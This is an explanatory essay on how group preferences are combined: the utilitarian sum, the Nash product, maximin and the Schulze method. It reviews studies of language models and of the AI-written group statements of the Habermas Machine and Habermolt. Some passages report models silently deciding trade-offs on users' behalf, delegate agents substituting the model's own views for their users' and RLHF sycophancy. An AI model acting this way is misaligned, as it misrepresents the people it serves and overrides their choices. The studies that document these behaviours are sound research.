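A utilitarian can also accept the even proposal, because utilitarians add up utilities, whereas the participants saw quantities of dollars, minutes, days and years. If each extra dollar is worth less than the one before, the dollar total overstates what the second and third groups gain from the lopsided proposal. Lawsky (2011) describes the same reasoning in tax theory, where a utilitarian who does not value equality for its own sake may still favour moving money from rich to poor.

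Choosing the proposal with the highest Nash product is the same as choosing the one with the highest sum of the logarithms of the gains. On a logarithmic scale, raising a group's saving from $1 to $51 adds 3.9, while raising it from $51 to $101 adds only 0.7. The lopsided proposal totals 9.2 and the even one 11.8, so a utilitarian who measured benefit on this scale would make the same choice as most participants.

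The scale doesn't have to be quite so steep. The even proposal wins whenever the first $50 is worth more than twice as much as the next $50. It is easy to believe that the benefit of shortening the wait for an appointment falls off this quickly, if the early cuts prevent an illness from getting worse. But a family with an ordinary income will probably value the second $50 it saves about as much as the first.

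People also seem to favour equality when the declining value of money can't justify it. Greene and Baron (2001), in *Intuitions about declining marginal utility*, had people rate how good various outcomes would be for an individual, and then judge distributions described in those ratings instead of in dollars or years. The ratings already allowed for the declining value of money, but people still discounted high ratings, as if utility itself were worth less to those who already had a lot of it.

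Greene and Baron call this an overextension of a sensible habit. Extra money usually matters less to people who have plenty, so we apply that discount even to figures that already include it. If they are right, part of the support for the Nash product comes from counting the discount twice. An egalitarian would reply that people are making no mistake, because a benefit matters more, morally, when it goes to someone who is badly off. The experiment can't show which reading is correct, since people would give the same answers under both.

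People's intuitions about which rule a group should follow depend on the circumstances. In *Experimental Assessment of Aggregation Principles in Argumentation-enabled Collective Intelligence*, Awad, Bonnefon and colleagues (2017) asked 400 Americans whether a divided committee should follow its majority or declare itself undecided. Support for following the majority was 68% when the decision would harm nobody in particular and 59% when it would harm a particular person, for example by banning a football player. Support was also lower when the committee had split 6 to 4 than when it had split 9 to 1. A person can reasonably want different rules for different decisions, so the rule they prefer for health proposals may not be the one they prefer for a city's school timetable.

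### Harsanyi's defence of the sum

Harsanyi defended the sum by asking what people would choose if they didn't know who they would be. Suppose you must pick one of the two health proposals before learning which group you belong to, with an equal chance of each. The lopsided proposal gives you a one-in-three chance of 1 and a two-in-three chance of 101, for an expected value of 67.7. The even proposal gives you 51 for certain. If the numbers are utilities, the lopsided proposal is the better choice. Because your expected utility is the total divided by the number of groups, the proposal with the largest sum is always the best choice under this reasoning. Harsanyi's theorem about weighted sums, which Wojtowicz and colleagues use, supports a similar conclusion from axioms instead of an imagined choice.

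Most people would probably prefer the certain 51, at least if the numbers were years of life. Harsanyi's answer was that utilities already include a person's attitude to risk. If someone prefers a sure 51 to a two-in-three chance of 101, then 101 is too high a figure for what that outcome is worth to them. The right response is to correct the numbers and then add them up.

John Rawls used the same device, which he called the veil of ignorance, and arrived at maximin. He argued that people behind the veil would have no grounds for treating every position as equally likely and, with their whole lives at stake, would guard against the worst one. Rawls also objected that utilitarianism treats a society as if it were one person. A gambler who loses at least had a chance of winning, but the members of the first group get $1 with no chance of getting the $101 that other people get.

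That last objection is serious, though it counts against other rules too. Under the Nash product, some people also give up gains so that others can have more, but at a different rate of exchange. Harsanyi bases his rate on equal concern for everyone and each person's own attitude to risk. A defender of the Nash product needs a comparable reason for its rate, and the popularity of its choices in a survey doesn't provide one.

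### How far the health experiment reaches

Popularity is still relevant to whether people will accept a decision. A health department that chose the lopsided proposal would have to defend it to a public that mostly sees the even one as the better compromise. But the experiment has limits even as evidence about acceptance.

Participants belonged to none of the three groups and had no stake in the outcome. They were American adults on an online platform who had completed at least 10,000 earlier tasks there, and only a fifth of those who took the entry test passed. They were asked about the best compromise, which some people may distinguish from the best decision. The instructions, at least in the version that the researchers gave to language models, added that several parties might have to accept a slightly worse outcome to balance the group's desires, which describes the even proposal rather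 well.

The groups were also equal in size. If the first group had had 3 people and the others 48 each, many participants might have accepted the lopsided proposal. The Nash product can account for group size by raising each group's gain to a power that depends on its share of the population, but the experiment doesn't show whether people's judgments follow that formula. Participants also had exact figures for every outcome and couldn't suggest a fourth proposal, whereas a person or program writing a compromise could.

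The choice between the rules may not often matter. Moore and colleagues applied both to three existing datasets:

| Dataset | Cases where the rules disagreed |
|---|---|
| Value Kaleidoscope (values for and against an action) | 1,521 of 98,694 (1.5%) |
| NLPositionality (ratings of behaviour by different age groups) | 3 of 291 (1.0%) |
| Moral Machine (countries' preferences about self-driving cars) | 89 of 12,600 (0.7%) |

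In one disagreement, a man considers sending flowers to his friend's girlfriend in the friend's name to patch up the couple's relationship. The verdict is against this under the sum but in favor of it under the Nash product. In another, children doing risky things is judged okay under the sum but bad under the Nash product.

Moore and colleagues call these rates ballpark figures because they depend heavily on how one turns opinions into numbers. The rate was 17% for their own randomly generated cases. Even a low rate can add up to many decisions if a program makes millions of them. The rules differ mainly when one option leaves somebody with very little, so the rare cases may be the ones people care about most.

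### What language models do when nobody names a rule

People can now describe their disagreement to a chatbot and ask it to choose. Moore and colleagues tested 2024 models on their health cases. In the 72 cases where the Nash product and the sum favoured different options, GPT-4 picked the Nash product's option 60 to 67 times and never picked the sum's. But when both rules favoured the same option, GPT-4 chose it only 16 to 26 times out of 40, so it wasn't reliably following either rule.

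Waterschoot, Tintarev and Barile (2025), in *Consistent Explainers or Unreliable Narrators?*, asked four small models to recommend items to groups of four without telling them which rule to use. Three models came closest to adding up everyone's ratings. The fourth, Gemma, mostly came closest to picking whatever had the highest rating from any one person. The models' explanations often didn't make clear how they had chosen. With 25 items to choose from, about three-quarters of Llama's explanations appealed to popularity without defining it, such as by saying it had picked "the most popular items".

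In August 2026, Du published a larger audit of three newer models, GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5 and Qwen 3.6 Plus. Each had to choose one of five options for two people. Half of the 2,000 cases used invented ratings from 0 to 10, and the other half used real ratings by pairs of people who had seen the same five films. In 1,200 cases, adding the ratings and least misery led to different options, as in the example with options C and D.

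Each model received every case in three versions. In one, the user only asked for a recommendation. In another, the user told the model to choose a reasonable way to combine the two people's preferences and briefly explain it. In the third, the user told the model not to decide how to trade off the preferences, and to ask first if different approaches would lead to different choices.

When the user simply asked for a recommendation, the models named a single option in 93 to 98% of the cases where the rules disagreed. The table shows how often that option matched the sum rule. Nearly all the others matched the least-misery rule. The last column comes from a separate test, in which Du gave the models 250 of the cases twice with the same wording.

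| Model | Simple request, invented ratings | Simple request, film ratings | Told to choose a rule, invented ratings | Told to choose a rule, film ratings | Changed its choice on a repeat |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 95.5% | 55.6% | 79.2% | 58.3% | 8.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 43.9% | 26.9% | 52.8% | 40.5% | 20.4% |
| Qwen 3.6 Plus | 59.2% | 60.9% | 81.0% | 86.0% | 10.0% |

None of the models follows one rule consistently. GPT-5.6 Sol looks almost purely additive on invented ratings but is close to evenly split on film ratings. Claude Sonnet 5 had about a one-in-five chance of giving a different answer when asked the same question again.

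When Du told the models which rule to use, they found the right option in all 1,500 trials, so the problem wasn't their arithmetic. Each case had only ten ratings, though. *The Pitfalls of Growing Group Complexity* (Waterschoot, Tintarev and Barile, 2025) found that smaller models began to make more mistakes once a case had over 100 ratings, so a model that handles two diners correctly might still fail with a large office.

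The percentages show which options the models chose, but not how they chose them. In the example, least misery and the Nash product both select D, so a model that picked D could have followed either rule or neither. Du didn't test the Nash product separately, so we can't tell from the audit whether these models share the preference that people showed in the health experiment.

### Who should choose the rule

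Du argues that when reasonable rules lead to different options, choosing the rule is part of the decision, and being able to apply a rule doesn't give a model the authority to choose it. Simply recommending option C settles how much the first person's misery counts, possibly without either person noticing.

The third version of the request shows that models can leave this choice to the user. When the rules disagreed, the models named an option in at most 0.1% of cases. They almost always explained which approach led to which option and asked the user to decide. When both people had the same favourite, GPT-5.6 Sol still recommended it every time, Claude Sonnet 5 in 98.5% of cases and Qwen 3.6 Plus in 82.8%.

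The models differed when the two people had different favourites but adding and least misery picked the same option. GPT-5.6 Sol recommended that option in only 1% of cases, compared with 65% for Claude Sonnet 5. Asking again is defensible here, since a third rule might pick a different option, but users would soon tire of a model that did so every time they wanted a dinner recommendation.

Handing the choice back also raises the question of who should get it. In Du's example, the user typing the request is one of the two people, and rated C at 1 and D at 4. If the model explains that adding the ratings leads to C and least misery leads to D, it in effect invites this user to pick the restaurant, while the other person, who rated C at 9, has no say. Explaining which rule leads to which option makes the trade-off clear, but it also lets people choose a rule because they like its result.

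A group can avoid this by agreeing on a rule before anyone rates the options. Friends who eat together every week don't know who will be the odd one out next month, so they are in roughly the position Harsanyi imagined. They can also take turns, so that whoever loses this week chooses next week. Families arguing over a school timetable can't do either so easily, because they already know which start time suits them and will live with the result for years.

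## A group statement written by AI: the Habermas Machine

A group that has to agree on a text, such as a recommendation from a citizens' assembly, can write a new option instead of choosing among existing ones. In *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (2024), Tessler, Bakker and colleagues, most of whom work at Google's AI laboratory, Google DeepMind, had an AI system write the text. They called the system the Habermas Machine after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, whom they credit with the idea that rational people who deliberate under ideal conditions will come to agree.

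### How a group gets its statement

About five people take part online without talking to each other. Each question, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16, takes about 15 minutes.

1. Each person privately writes an opinion with reasons, in about 65 words on average.
2. A language model reads all the opinions and writes 16 candidate statements for the group.
3. A second model predicts how each person would rank the 16 candidates, given what that person wrote.
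4. A voting rule called the Schulze method combines the predicted rankings and picks a winner. The system repeats steps 2 to 4 until it has several statements to show.
5. The people rank those statements themselves, and the Schulze method picks a winner again.
6. Each person privately writes a critique of the winner.
7. The system writes and selects revised statements in the same way, now using the critiques as well, and the people rank these too.
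8. Everyone chooses between the first winner and the revised one.

The simulated election in steps 3 and 4 resembles the one in Pittsburgh, where a model of each participant voted on food donations. But each Pittsburgh model was based on dozens of that person's own choices, while the Habermas Machine bases its predictions on one paragraph from each person, plus what it learned from the rankings of 2,473 earlier participants. People can overrule its predictions in step 5, but only by choosing among the statements that won a simulated election.

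### The Schulze method

Markus Schulze proposed this rule in 1997. According to *The Schulze Method of Voting* (Schulze, 2018), more than 200 organizations now use it, including the Debian software project and several Pirate Parties. The rule starts from head-to-head comparisons. Suppose nine people rank three drafts. Four rank them A, B, C, two rank them B, C, A, and three rank them C, A, B. The table shows how many people prefer the draft in each row to the draft in each column.

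| | to A | to B | to C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prefer A | – | **7** | 4 |
| Prefer B | 2 | – | **6** |
| Prefer C | **5** | 3 | – |

A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, so majority voting produces a Condorcet cycle. The Schulze method breaks the cycle by comparing chains of wins, where each chain is as strong as its weakest win. C beats A directly with 5 votes. But A beats B with 7 and B beats C with 6, so the chain from A to C has a strength of 6. Since 6 is more than 5, A ranks above C. The next table gives the strongest chain from each draft to each other draft.

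| | to A | to B | to C |
|---|---|---|---|
| From A | – | 7 | 6 |
| From B | 5 | – | 6 |
| From C | 5 | 5 | – |

A has the stronger chain against both rivals, so A wins. The method in effect sets aside the narrowest of the three majorities, the 5 to 4 for C over A. A draft that beats every other head to head always wins outright, as *Axiomatic Tools for Separating Electoral Control Types, with Applications to Concrete Systems* (2026) notes.

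Tessler and colleagues chose the Schulze method because similar statements don't split the vote. A language model asked for 16 statements will probably produce several nearly identical ones. Suppose three people in a group of five want a sugar tax and two don't, and the model writes three versions of the statement in favour and one against. If people voted only for their favourite, each version in favour might get one vote, and the statement against would win with two. Under the Schulze method, every version in favour beats the statement against by 3 to 2, so one of them wins.

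Kahng and colleagues, who studied the Pittsburgh system, proved that under rules that follow consistent majorities, such as the Schulze method, small errors in predicted rankings can change the outcome even when they would not change it under a Borda count. But Borda is vulnerable to near-copies, as the paraphrased chatbot answers showed. A system that both generates the options and predicts the votes is exposed to both problems.

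### The 2022 version and its adjustable rule

The Habermas Machine grew out of a system that added up scores instead of counting rankings. Bakker, Chadwick and colleagues (2022), in *Fine-tuning language models to find agreement among humans with diverse preferences*, also had a model write 16 candidates for a small group. A second model predicted how strongly each person would agree with each candidate, and a formula combined the predictions:

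group score = (average of u^(1−α))^(1/(1−α))

Here u is one person's predicted agreement, and α sets how strongly the formula penalizes inequality. At α = 0, the formula gives the average, which picks the same statement as the utilitarian sum. As α approaches 1, it approaches the geometric mean, which picks the same statement as the Nash product. As α grows without limit, it approaches the lowest predicted agreement in the group, which gives maximin.

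Suppose four out of five people would rate a statement 7 out of 7 and the fifth would rate it 1, while all five would rate a blander statement 5. The first statement has a higher average, 5.8 to 5, but the blander one has a higher geometric mean, 5 to about 4.7, and also wins under maximin, which compares the lowest ratings, 5 to 1.

Bakker and colleagues tested whether the setting mattered to real groups and found no reliable difference. Statements chosen by the average, the Nash product and maximin got similar ratings, both on average and from the least satisfied member. In the only statistically significant comparison, the least satisfied member rated statements chosen by the average higher than those chosen by maximin, the opposite of what maximin is meant to achieve.

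The researchers suggest that choosing by the average already helped dissenters, so all three rules gave similar results. That fits what Moore and colleagues found in their datasets, where the sum and the Nash product rarely gave different results. Maximin also depends entirely on one person's predicted score, so a single bad prediction can make it choose the wrong draft. The rule made little difference with these drafts and this predictor, but groups may still prefer one rule to another.

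One group of four discussed whether to ban smoking in the home, which three members opposed and one supported. The system's statement called for a ban in public places, which nobody had opposed, and said that people should make their own decisions at home. The three opponents agreed with the statement, two of them strongly, and the supporter somewhat disagreed. The statement was worded courteously, but it followed the majority on smoking in the home.

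The statements depended on what each group had written. The researchers sometimes left out one or two people's opinions without telling them. Those people agreed with their group's statement about half a point less on the seven-point scale than the people whose opinions the system had used, though they thought it was just as well written.

The later switch to rankings removed the need to assume that strength of feeling can be compared between people. In *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?*, Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2026) call that assumption questionable.

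### Against human mediators

In all, 5,734 people in the United Kingdom took part in the Habermas Machine research. For the comparison with human mediators, Tessler and colleagues recruited 75 groups of six and picked one member of each group at random as mediator. They trained the mediators and offered them a bonus for every statement the group preferred to the machine's, worth up to about half their base pay. The other members then saw one statement from the mediator and one from the machine, with no round of critiques.

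Participants preferred the machine's statement to an amateur's 56% of the time, a modest lead. The experiment did not test the machine against professionals. The machine's statements were also longer, averaging 126 words to the amateurs' 105, and length affected people's ratings. Participants still agreed more with the machine's statements after the researchers adjusted for length.

Another 155 people from outside the groups compared the two kinds of statement. They found the machine's statements clearer, more informative and less likely to reflect the writer's own opinion. They saw no difference in whether the statements summarized the group's opinions fairly or included the minority's view. The machine was also faster, taking seconds while the human mediators took several minutes.

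Critiques improved the statements. In the three main experiments, with 1,692 people in 349 groups, participants preferred the revised statement to the first one 64 to 68% of the time. They might have preferred it only because they had put work into it. So the researchers had another 245 people write critiques and then rank statements from two versions of the machine, one of which never received the critiques. They still ranked the statements that used their critiques above those that didn't.

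### What did most of the work

Tessler and colleagues also removed parts of the system one at a time and found that the simulated election mattered most for how strongly groups endorsed the statements. Most of the benefit came from checking many drafts against each person's likely view before showing the group any of them.

In the 2022 results, training the writing model on good statements raised average agreement more than the selection step did, but selection seems to have won over the last dissenter. In 41% of rounds on questions that divided the group, the full system produced a statement that everyone at least somewhat agreed with. Without selection, it did so in 32% of rounds, no better than an untrained model that had only seen a few examples.

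The predicting model has to be good at this one job. The researchers' small model, trained specially for it, did better than Gemini 1.5 Pro, a much larger general-purpose model of the time that was given only instructions.

### Whether groups became less divided

Before and after the session, participants said how far they agreed with a position such as "taxes are too high". Tessler and colleagues measured a group's agreement as the gap between the percentages of members on each side, so a group split 4 to 1 scores 60 points and a group split 3 to 2 scores 20. Average agreement rose by 6 to 9 points in the three main experiments. In the first experiment, the share of groups with everyone on the same side rose from 23% to 39%.

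Seeing other people's opinions doesn't explain the change, because another 372 participants read and rated each other's opinions without any group statement, and their agreement stayed the same. The change may come from having any good mediator write a statement, whether human or AI, since groups also converged in the rounds where they preferred the human mediator's statement. No group in these experiments discussed the question directly, so the results can't show whether the machine does better than an ordinary discussion.

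Participants said they hadn't changed their minds after 60% of rounds, and that they had moved towards the group after 30%. Yet after two-thirds of rounds they said the final group statement expressed their current view better than their own original paragraph did. Some may simply have found it better written.

### How much the minority counted

A group can become less divided because the minority gives in. To measure how much the group statements reflected the minority's view, Tessler and colleagues used a program that turns a text into a list of numbers representing its meaning. They used these numbers to place each opinion and each group statement on a line from "disagree" to "agree". If the minority's opinions sit at 0 and the majority's at 100, a statement at 71 gives the minority a weight of 0.29.

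In divided groups, the minority made up 29% of members on average. Its weight was 0.29 in the first statements and rose to 0.36 in the revised ones. This is probably because when a first draft suits the majority, most critiques come from the minority, and the AI revises the statement in response to them.

The measure is rough. A text's place on the line accounted for only about 41% of the variation in how strongly its author agreed or disagreed with the position. A statement can also fall in the middle by being vague, without offering the minority anything it wants.

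The statements gave the minority more than its share of the wording, but opinions moved, on balance, towards the majority. The majority grew in 29 to 32% of divided rounds and the minority in 20 to 26%. Groups that saw more majority-leaning statements were no more likely to move that way, which counts against the simplest explanation, that repetition wore the minority down. Perhaps people found the majority's reasons persuasive once they saw them fairly stated, or perhaps they just learned that they were outnumbered.

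### A virtual citizens' assembly

A citizens' assembly brings together a small, representative group of people to discuss public questions. In April and May 2023, Tessler and colleagues held an online version with 200 people who matched the UK population by age, gender, ethnicity, region and social class. The Sortition Foundation, a non-profit that helps run such assemblies, recruited them. In three weekly one-hour sessions, small groups used the machine to discuss the same nine questions. Unlike most real assemblies, this one had no expert witnesses or time for fact-finding.

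Agreement within groups rose about as much as it had in the earlier experiments. Every group had the same nine questions, so the researchers could also compare groups with each other. On five of the questions, they found some evidence that separate groups moved in the same direction.

| Position | Agreed before | Agreed after |
|---|---|---|
| Reduce the number of people in prison | 60% | 75% |
| Make it easier for asylum seekers to enter the UK | 39% | 51% |
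| Encourage national pride | 42% | 57% |
| Raise the minimum wage | 77% | 85% |
| Reach net zero emissions | 75% | 80% |

The evidence is strong for the first two and marginal for the other three. Opinions on Brexit did not move at all.

If an AI system moves many separate groups the same way, the system may be biased. The researchers checked whether groups that saw more statements leaning towards "agree" were more likely to move towards agreement. The estimate was slightly positive but could be due to chance, so the test is reassuring but doesn't rule out bias. Because all 200 people used the machine, we can't tell how opinions would have moved in an assembly without it.

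### People whose votes the model predicts badly

Everyone has one vote in the simulated election, but the model may predict some people's votes less accurately than others'. Tessler, Evans and colleagues compare this problem to a ballot paper that confuses some voters more than others. Those most at risk are people who struggle to put their views into writing, people who use non-standard English, and people unlike those who supplied the training data. For example, the participants whose rankings trained the machine included too few people over 65.

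Tessler, Evans and colleagues suggest sensible but untested remedies. The system could show people its predictions and let them correct mistakes, ask a follow-up question when a prediction is uncertain, or allow for that uncertainty when it counts the votes. The real ranking in step 5 already gives some protection. But if the model wrongly predicts someone's preferences, it may rule out drafts that person would have liked before anyone sees them.

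They also acknowledge that the system assumes sincerity. A participant who wants the statement to favor her view might write a more extreme opinion than she holds. Nothing depended on the result in the experiments, so participants had little reason to do this.

### Trust that rests on a misunderstanding

Participants knew that an algorithm had written the statements. Tessler, Evans and colleagues report that participants generally liked the process and almost never felt pushed towards a view. In a letter to *Science* in May 2025, Joshua Cohen and Henrik Kugelberg questioned the value of participants' trust in the system. According to MINT's short summary, *Letter in Science (2025)*, they argue that people may have trusted the system because they thought it was objective. But its designers had made choices, including how to rank statements and how to tune the models, that they could have made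 differently.

In the terms used for Boston's timetable, people may perceive a legitimacy that the machine hasn't earned. People at least know to look out for a human mediator's leanings. The 2026 paper focuses more on the opposite problem, that people may reject good results because an algorithm produced them. Its main remedy, explaining how the system works and letting people check how it has interpreted their views, would help with both problems. Researchers could settle part of the dispute by telling half the groups which voting rule the machine uses and what other rules might have selected, then comparing how strongly the two halves endorse their statements.

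### Whether agreement is the right aim

Several critics say that the machine gets Habermas wrong. Palomo Hernández (2025), in *Towards Automating Deliberation?*, argues that Habermas wanted people to enter a discussion open to agreement, not to make agreement the goal. Habermas called consensus "unattainable". On this view, the important things are that people give each other reasons and that any conclusion stays open to challenge. But users of the machine write two short texts, rank some statements, and never answer one another. Zaghouani (2026), in *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs*, describes a similar argument by Volpe that optimizing for consensus may conflict with people's autonomy in communicating with each other.

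Palomo Hernández adds that participants had no control over the agenda, because a language model proposed the questions and the designers removed those they thought likely to provoke offensive comments. This is a fair criticism of the experiments but, as he accepts, not of the machine, because a group could bring its own question. He also describes the system's standard of fairness as utilitarian. That was true of the main 2022 model, but the Habermas Machine counts rankings instead of adding up people's satisfaction.

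Tessler, Evans and colleagues reply that the goal is common ground, meaning claims that people accept for the purposes of a discussion without necessarily believing them. A statement could record where the group agrees and disagrees, and so set the agenda for the next meeting. It would be a proposal that people could criticize or reject, not a binding policy.

In principle, this answers the charge that the machine can't accommodate disagreement. But the researchers trained the system to find statements that people would endorse, so a statement that describes a disagreement will do well only if people like that kind of statement. The reply also doesn't address the complaint that participants never argue with each other. Tessler, Evans and colleagues say that private contributions protect people from social pressure, but accept that people may miss out on the trust and empathy that come from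 meeting in person. Whether protection from pressure matters more than trust and empathy probably depends on the occasion. Neighbours who have to live with a decision and with each other have more reason to meet than 200 strangers advising on prison policy.

### Politics without parties or unions

Oleart and Palomo Hernández (2025), in *Why AI Technosolutionism Harms Democracy and Deliberation*, object to the whole approach and call it a sort of "deliberation without citizens". They think democracy depends on parties, trade unions and social movements that can fight for people who lack power. A tool that collects opinions from isolated individuals and returns an agreed text leaves these groups out. They also distrust the tool's origin, since a company like Google gains from appearing to serve democracy while it resists pressure to change.

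Much of this applies equally to citizens' assemblies run entirely by people, which Oleart and Palomo Hernández also criticize. Readers who think such assemblies are useful will worry less about a tool for running them. But the machine could worsen the problem by making consultation so cheap to run that a government can always point to a consensus statement when a union objects.

Tessler, Evans and colleagues see the machine as an addition to existing politics. They suggest uses in neighbourhood associations, school boards and universities, and even in drafting a party's platform, where the collective actors would use it themselves. They leave open who should train and run such a system, which is the part of the objection about Google.

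### What a smooth statement can hide

Bakker and colleagues warned in 2022 that somebody could present a consensus statement as unanimous when it wasn't. This might easily happen with the statement from the group that discussed smoking, which reads as the settled view of four people even though one of them wanted the opposite.

Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and Jirotka (2026), in *From Sycophantic Consensus to Pluralistic Repair*, make a related argument about chatbots. They argue that RLHF teaches chatbots to agree with whoever is talking, because people like to hear that they are right, and that real conflicts of values should stay visible in a conversation. Their evidence concerns chatbots talking to one person, not mediators, but the Habermas Machine was also trained on people's approval, which similarly rewards smoothing over disagreement.

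Zaghouani proposes that each statement include a line naming the conflicts that remain, and that participants be able to formally challenge any clause that misrepresents them. Publishing the final ratings next to the statement would also help, since readers could see that one person in four disagreed. Another solution is to choose a set of statements instead of one, with formal guarantees that sizeable minorities get a statement they support.

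The risk of hidden disagreement grows with the size of the group. Tessler, Evans and colleagues worry that a statement written to please a thousand people might be short and bland, and that nobody could check it against a thousand opinions. They propose working in layers. A thousand residents would form 100 tables of ten, each with its own statement. The machine would then look for common ground among the tables in each cluster of ten, and finally among the ten clusters. People could inspect the statements at every level. But a view held by two people at every table would be in the minority at each stage, and could disappear by the last one even though 200 residents held it.

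### Habermolt: AI delegates that deliberate for people

Oleart and Palomo Hernández wrote in 2025 that the Habermas Machine had been used only in experiments, and that its designers said they did not intend to use it publicly. One of those designers, Michiel Bakker, has since worked with a different team to put a related idea on a public website. *HABERMOLT* (Low, Duys and colleagues, 2026) describes a platform where AI agents deliberate for people, who don't have to take part themselves.

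An agent first interviews its user and stores what it learns in a text file that serves as its memory. It then checks the open discussions at regular intervals, joins those where it judges that it knows enough, and writes an opinion on the user's behalf. It can also propose a group statement, and it ranks everyone's proposals. The platform uses the Schulze method to pick the current winner. When a new proposal arrives, the platform places it in the middle of each existing ranking until the agents next update their votes. Users can edit anything their agent has written. By the time of the paper, the site had hosted 140 deliberations with 159 agents and 2,404 opinions.

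The agents tended to sound alike. Low and colleagues measured the similarity of opinions within a discussion, where a score of 1 means identical in meaning. Opinions that agents wrote from memory averaged 0.745, compared with 0.649 for opinions written after an interview on the specific topic. In one discussion, 36 of 54 opinions began with the same four words. Agents with longer memories were no more distinctive. Only 33 opinions came from topic interviews, and the people who completed one may differ from other users. Still, the pattern suggests that agents often fill gaps in what they know about a person with the language model's own views. If so, many of the votes in the election reflect the model's views.

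In ten of the discussions, the researchers also compared ten ways of producing a group statement from the same opinions. Two AI models judged how well each statement represented each agent's user and how easily a policymaker could act on it. The platform's own method came first for representation, but the judges gave it only 2.2 and 1.5 out of 5 for being actionable. A single request to a language model to "be specific" scored 3.9 and 2.9. A statement that names a deadline or says who must pay gives somebody a reason to object, so a procedure that seeks broad acceptance will tend to omit such details. The Habermas Machine faces the same pressure, although no one has measured it there in this way. The scores don't show what the users thought of the statements.

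The platform relies on users to catch their agents' mistakes, and emails each user weekly with an action that may have misrepresented them. Of 91 users whose agents had run on the site and submitted an opinion, only 8 had ever revised one. The rest may have been satisfied, but it seems more likely that most never looked. In Pittsburgh, participants who finished the study had at least inspected their models and chosen the one that would vote for them.

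When a user corrects her agent, the correction changes its memory and therefore its future opinions, but the opinions it has already submitted in other discussions stay the same unless she finds and edits each one.

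## Statements with a guarantee for minorities

The Habermas Machine chooses among 16 drafts at a time, but a language model could write endlessly many others. Winning the vote shows only that a group prefers one draft to 15 alternatives, and a minority might have preferred almost anything else the model could have written. Adding drafts doesn't solve this, because the Schulze method follows the majority regardless of the number of drafts. Tessler and colleagues found that minorities influenced the wording, but that was an average over their experiments and doesn't guarantee that a minority in another group will have any influence.

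### A veto that grows with the size of the group

*Finding Common Ground in a Sea of Alternatives* (Chooi, Gölz and colleagues, 2026) proposes a stricter test, the proportional veto core, which the economist Hervé Moulin introduced in 1981. A group can block a statement if there are enough other statements that every member prefers to it, and larger groups need fewer. The core consists of the statements that no group can block.

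With n people and m statements, a group of t people can block a statement if they all rank the same s statements above it and

s/m > 1 − t/n

For ten statements and five people, this gives the following thresholds.

| People in the group | Statements they must all rank higher |
|---|---|
| 1 | 9 |
| 2 | 7 |
| 3 | 5 |
| 4 | 3 |
| 5 | 1 |

One person can therefore block only her last choice. Two people can block a statement if both rank it below the same seven others, but six are not enough, because 7/10 is more than 1 − 2/5 and 6/10 is not.

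Suppose ten statements run from A, a total ban on something, to J, no restrictions. Three people rank them from A to J and two rank them from J to A. A wins under majority voting, the Schulze method and the Borda count, even though two of the five people like it least. Under the veto rule, those two can block A, B and C because they rank at least seven statements above each one. The other three can block F to J. That leaves D and E, which are both in the half the majority prefers and not among the three statements the minority likes least. Unlike a welfare floor, the rule doesn't require numbers for how much each person gains or loses.

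### Extending the veto to unwritten statements

Nobody can count statements that a model hasn't written, so Chooi and colleagues replace the count with a probability. A group of t out of n people can block a statement if they prefer more than a 1 − t/n + ε share of what the model would write. Without the slack ε, the core can be empty, because with infinitely many statements there may always be a slightly better one.

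A statement's critical ε is the smallest slack at which nobody can block it, and it measures how far the statement is from common ground. In the example, the two dissenters can block A if they prefer more than 60% of the statements to it. They prefer 90%, so A's critical ε is 0.3. For D and E it is 0.

The method for finding such a statement is simple:

1. The model writes a batch of drafts.
2. Someone picked at random removes the draft she likes least.
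3. Further people, also picked at random, do the same until one draft remains.

In the example, this takes nine removals. E survives if the majority makes five of them and the minority four, and D survives if the majority makes six and the minority three.

The method works because each person who takes a turn removes a draft they like less than the eventual winner. A group with many turns removes many such drafts, so too few remain that all its members could prefer to the winner. Chooi and colleagues prove that, with enough drafts, the winner is very likely to be in the core for the whole population, within the chosen slack. The number of drafts needed doesn't depend on the size of the population.

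It does depend heavily on the slack. For a slack of 0.1 and 95% reliability, the paper's formula requires about 10,800 drafts and almost as many turns. Nobody could pick a least favourite from thousands of drafts, and doing it in pairs could take 58 million comparisons. A cleverer method might need fewer, but the paper proves that in the worst case the number must grow in proportion to 1/ε².

Producing a suitable draft is much easier than recognizing it. With the same slack, 30 random drafts will include a suitable one at least 95% of the time. With 16 drafts, as in each round of the Habermas Machine, the chance that none is suitable could be as high as 19%, whatever voting rule is then used.

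### The choice of model affects the veto

Because the veto depends on what the model tends to write, the choice of model becomes part of the voting rule. Chooi and colleagues imagine a model that writes 99 neutral summaries and one statement insulting a minority. If people regard the neutral summaries as interchangeable and a slight majority prefers the insult, the Schulze method selects the insult, because it gives 99 near-copies no more weight than one. Under the veto rule with no slack, any group of more than 1% of the people can block the insult if they all prefer the neutral summaries.

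The same feature can also hurt a minority. Suppose half of the model's drafts were versions of A, the total ban. To block A, the two dissenters must prefer more than 60% of the drafts to their favourite version of A, but they would now prefer only 50%. A model whose drafts favour the majority's position can thus remove a minority's veto even though nobody has changed their mind.

Chooi and colleagues acknowledge that the people affected must find the mix of drafts broadly acceptable. They suggest, among other things, picking people at random and having the model write from each person's point of view.

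### Tests with simulated voters

The experiments used this approach with fictional personas informed by the US census. For each of six political topics, the researchers drew ten populations of 100 adults from a set of these personas. GPT-5 mini wrote a statement for each persona and then ranked all 100 statements as that persona would. The researchers gave each voting rule only 20 voters and 20 statements, then measured its winning statement against all 100 voters and statements.

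The table gives the average critical ε on abortion, where lower is better. The last column is for populations made up only of conservatives.

| How the statement was chosen | Mixed voters | Conservative voters |
|---|---|---|
| Vetoes | 0.0008 | 0.0013 |
| Borda count | 0.0075 | – |
| Schulze method | 0.0108 | – |
| Most first places | 0.0865 | – |
| At random | 0.0609 | 0.1751 |
| Written by GPT, given only the topic | 0.0103 | 0.2775 |
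| Written by GPT, given the 20 statements | 0.0055 | 0.2313 |
| Written by GPT, given the 20 voters' descriptions | 0.0030 | 0.1065 |

The veto method did best, but the Schulze method was not far behind. A critical ε of 0.01 means a group could have blocked the statement with only about 1% of the population to spare. Majority rule seldom failed a minority badly in these mixed populations, so the case against it here rests on the possibility that it can.

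The results for conservatives are more worrying. A statement that GPT wrote from the topic alone did worse than one picked at random, and a large gap remained even when GPT had a description of the voters. Chooi and colleagues had expected problems because developers train such models to suit the general public. A town council in a very conservative area could therefore get a poor "consensus" from a model that does well with a national sample.

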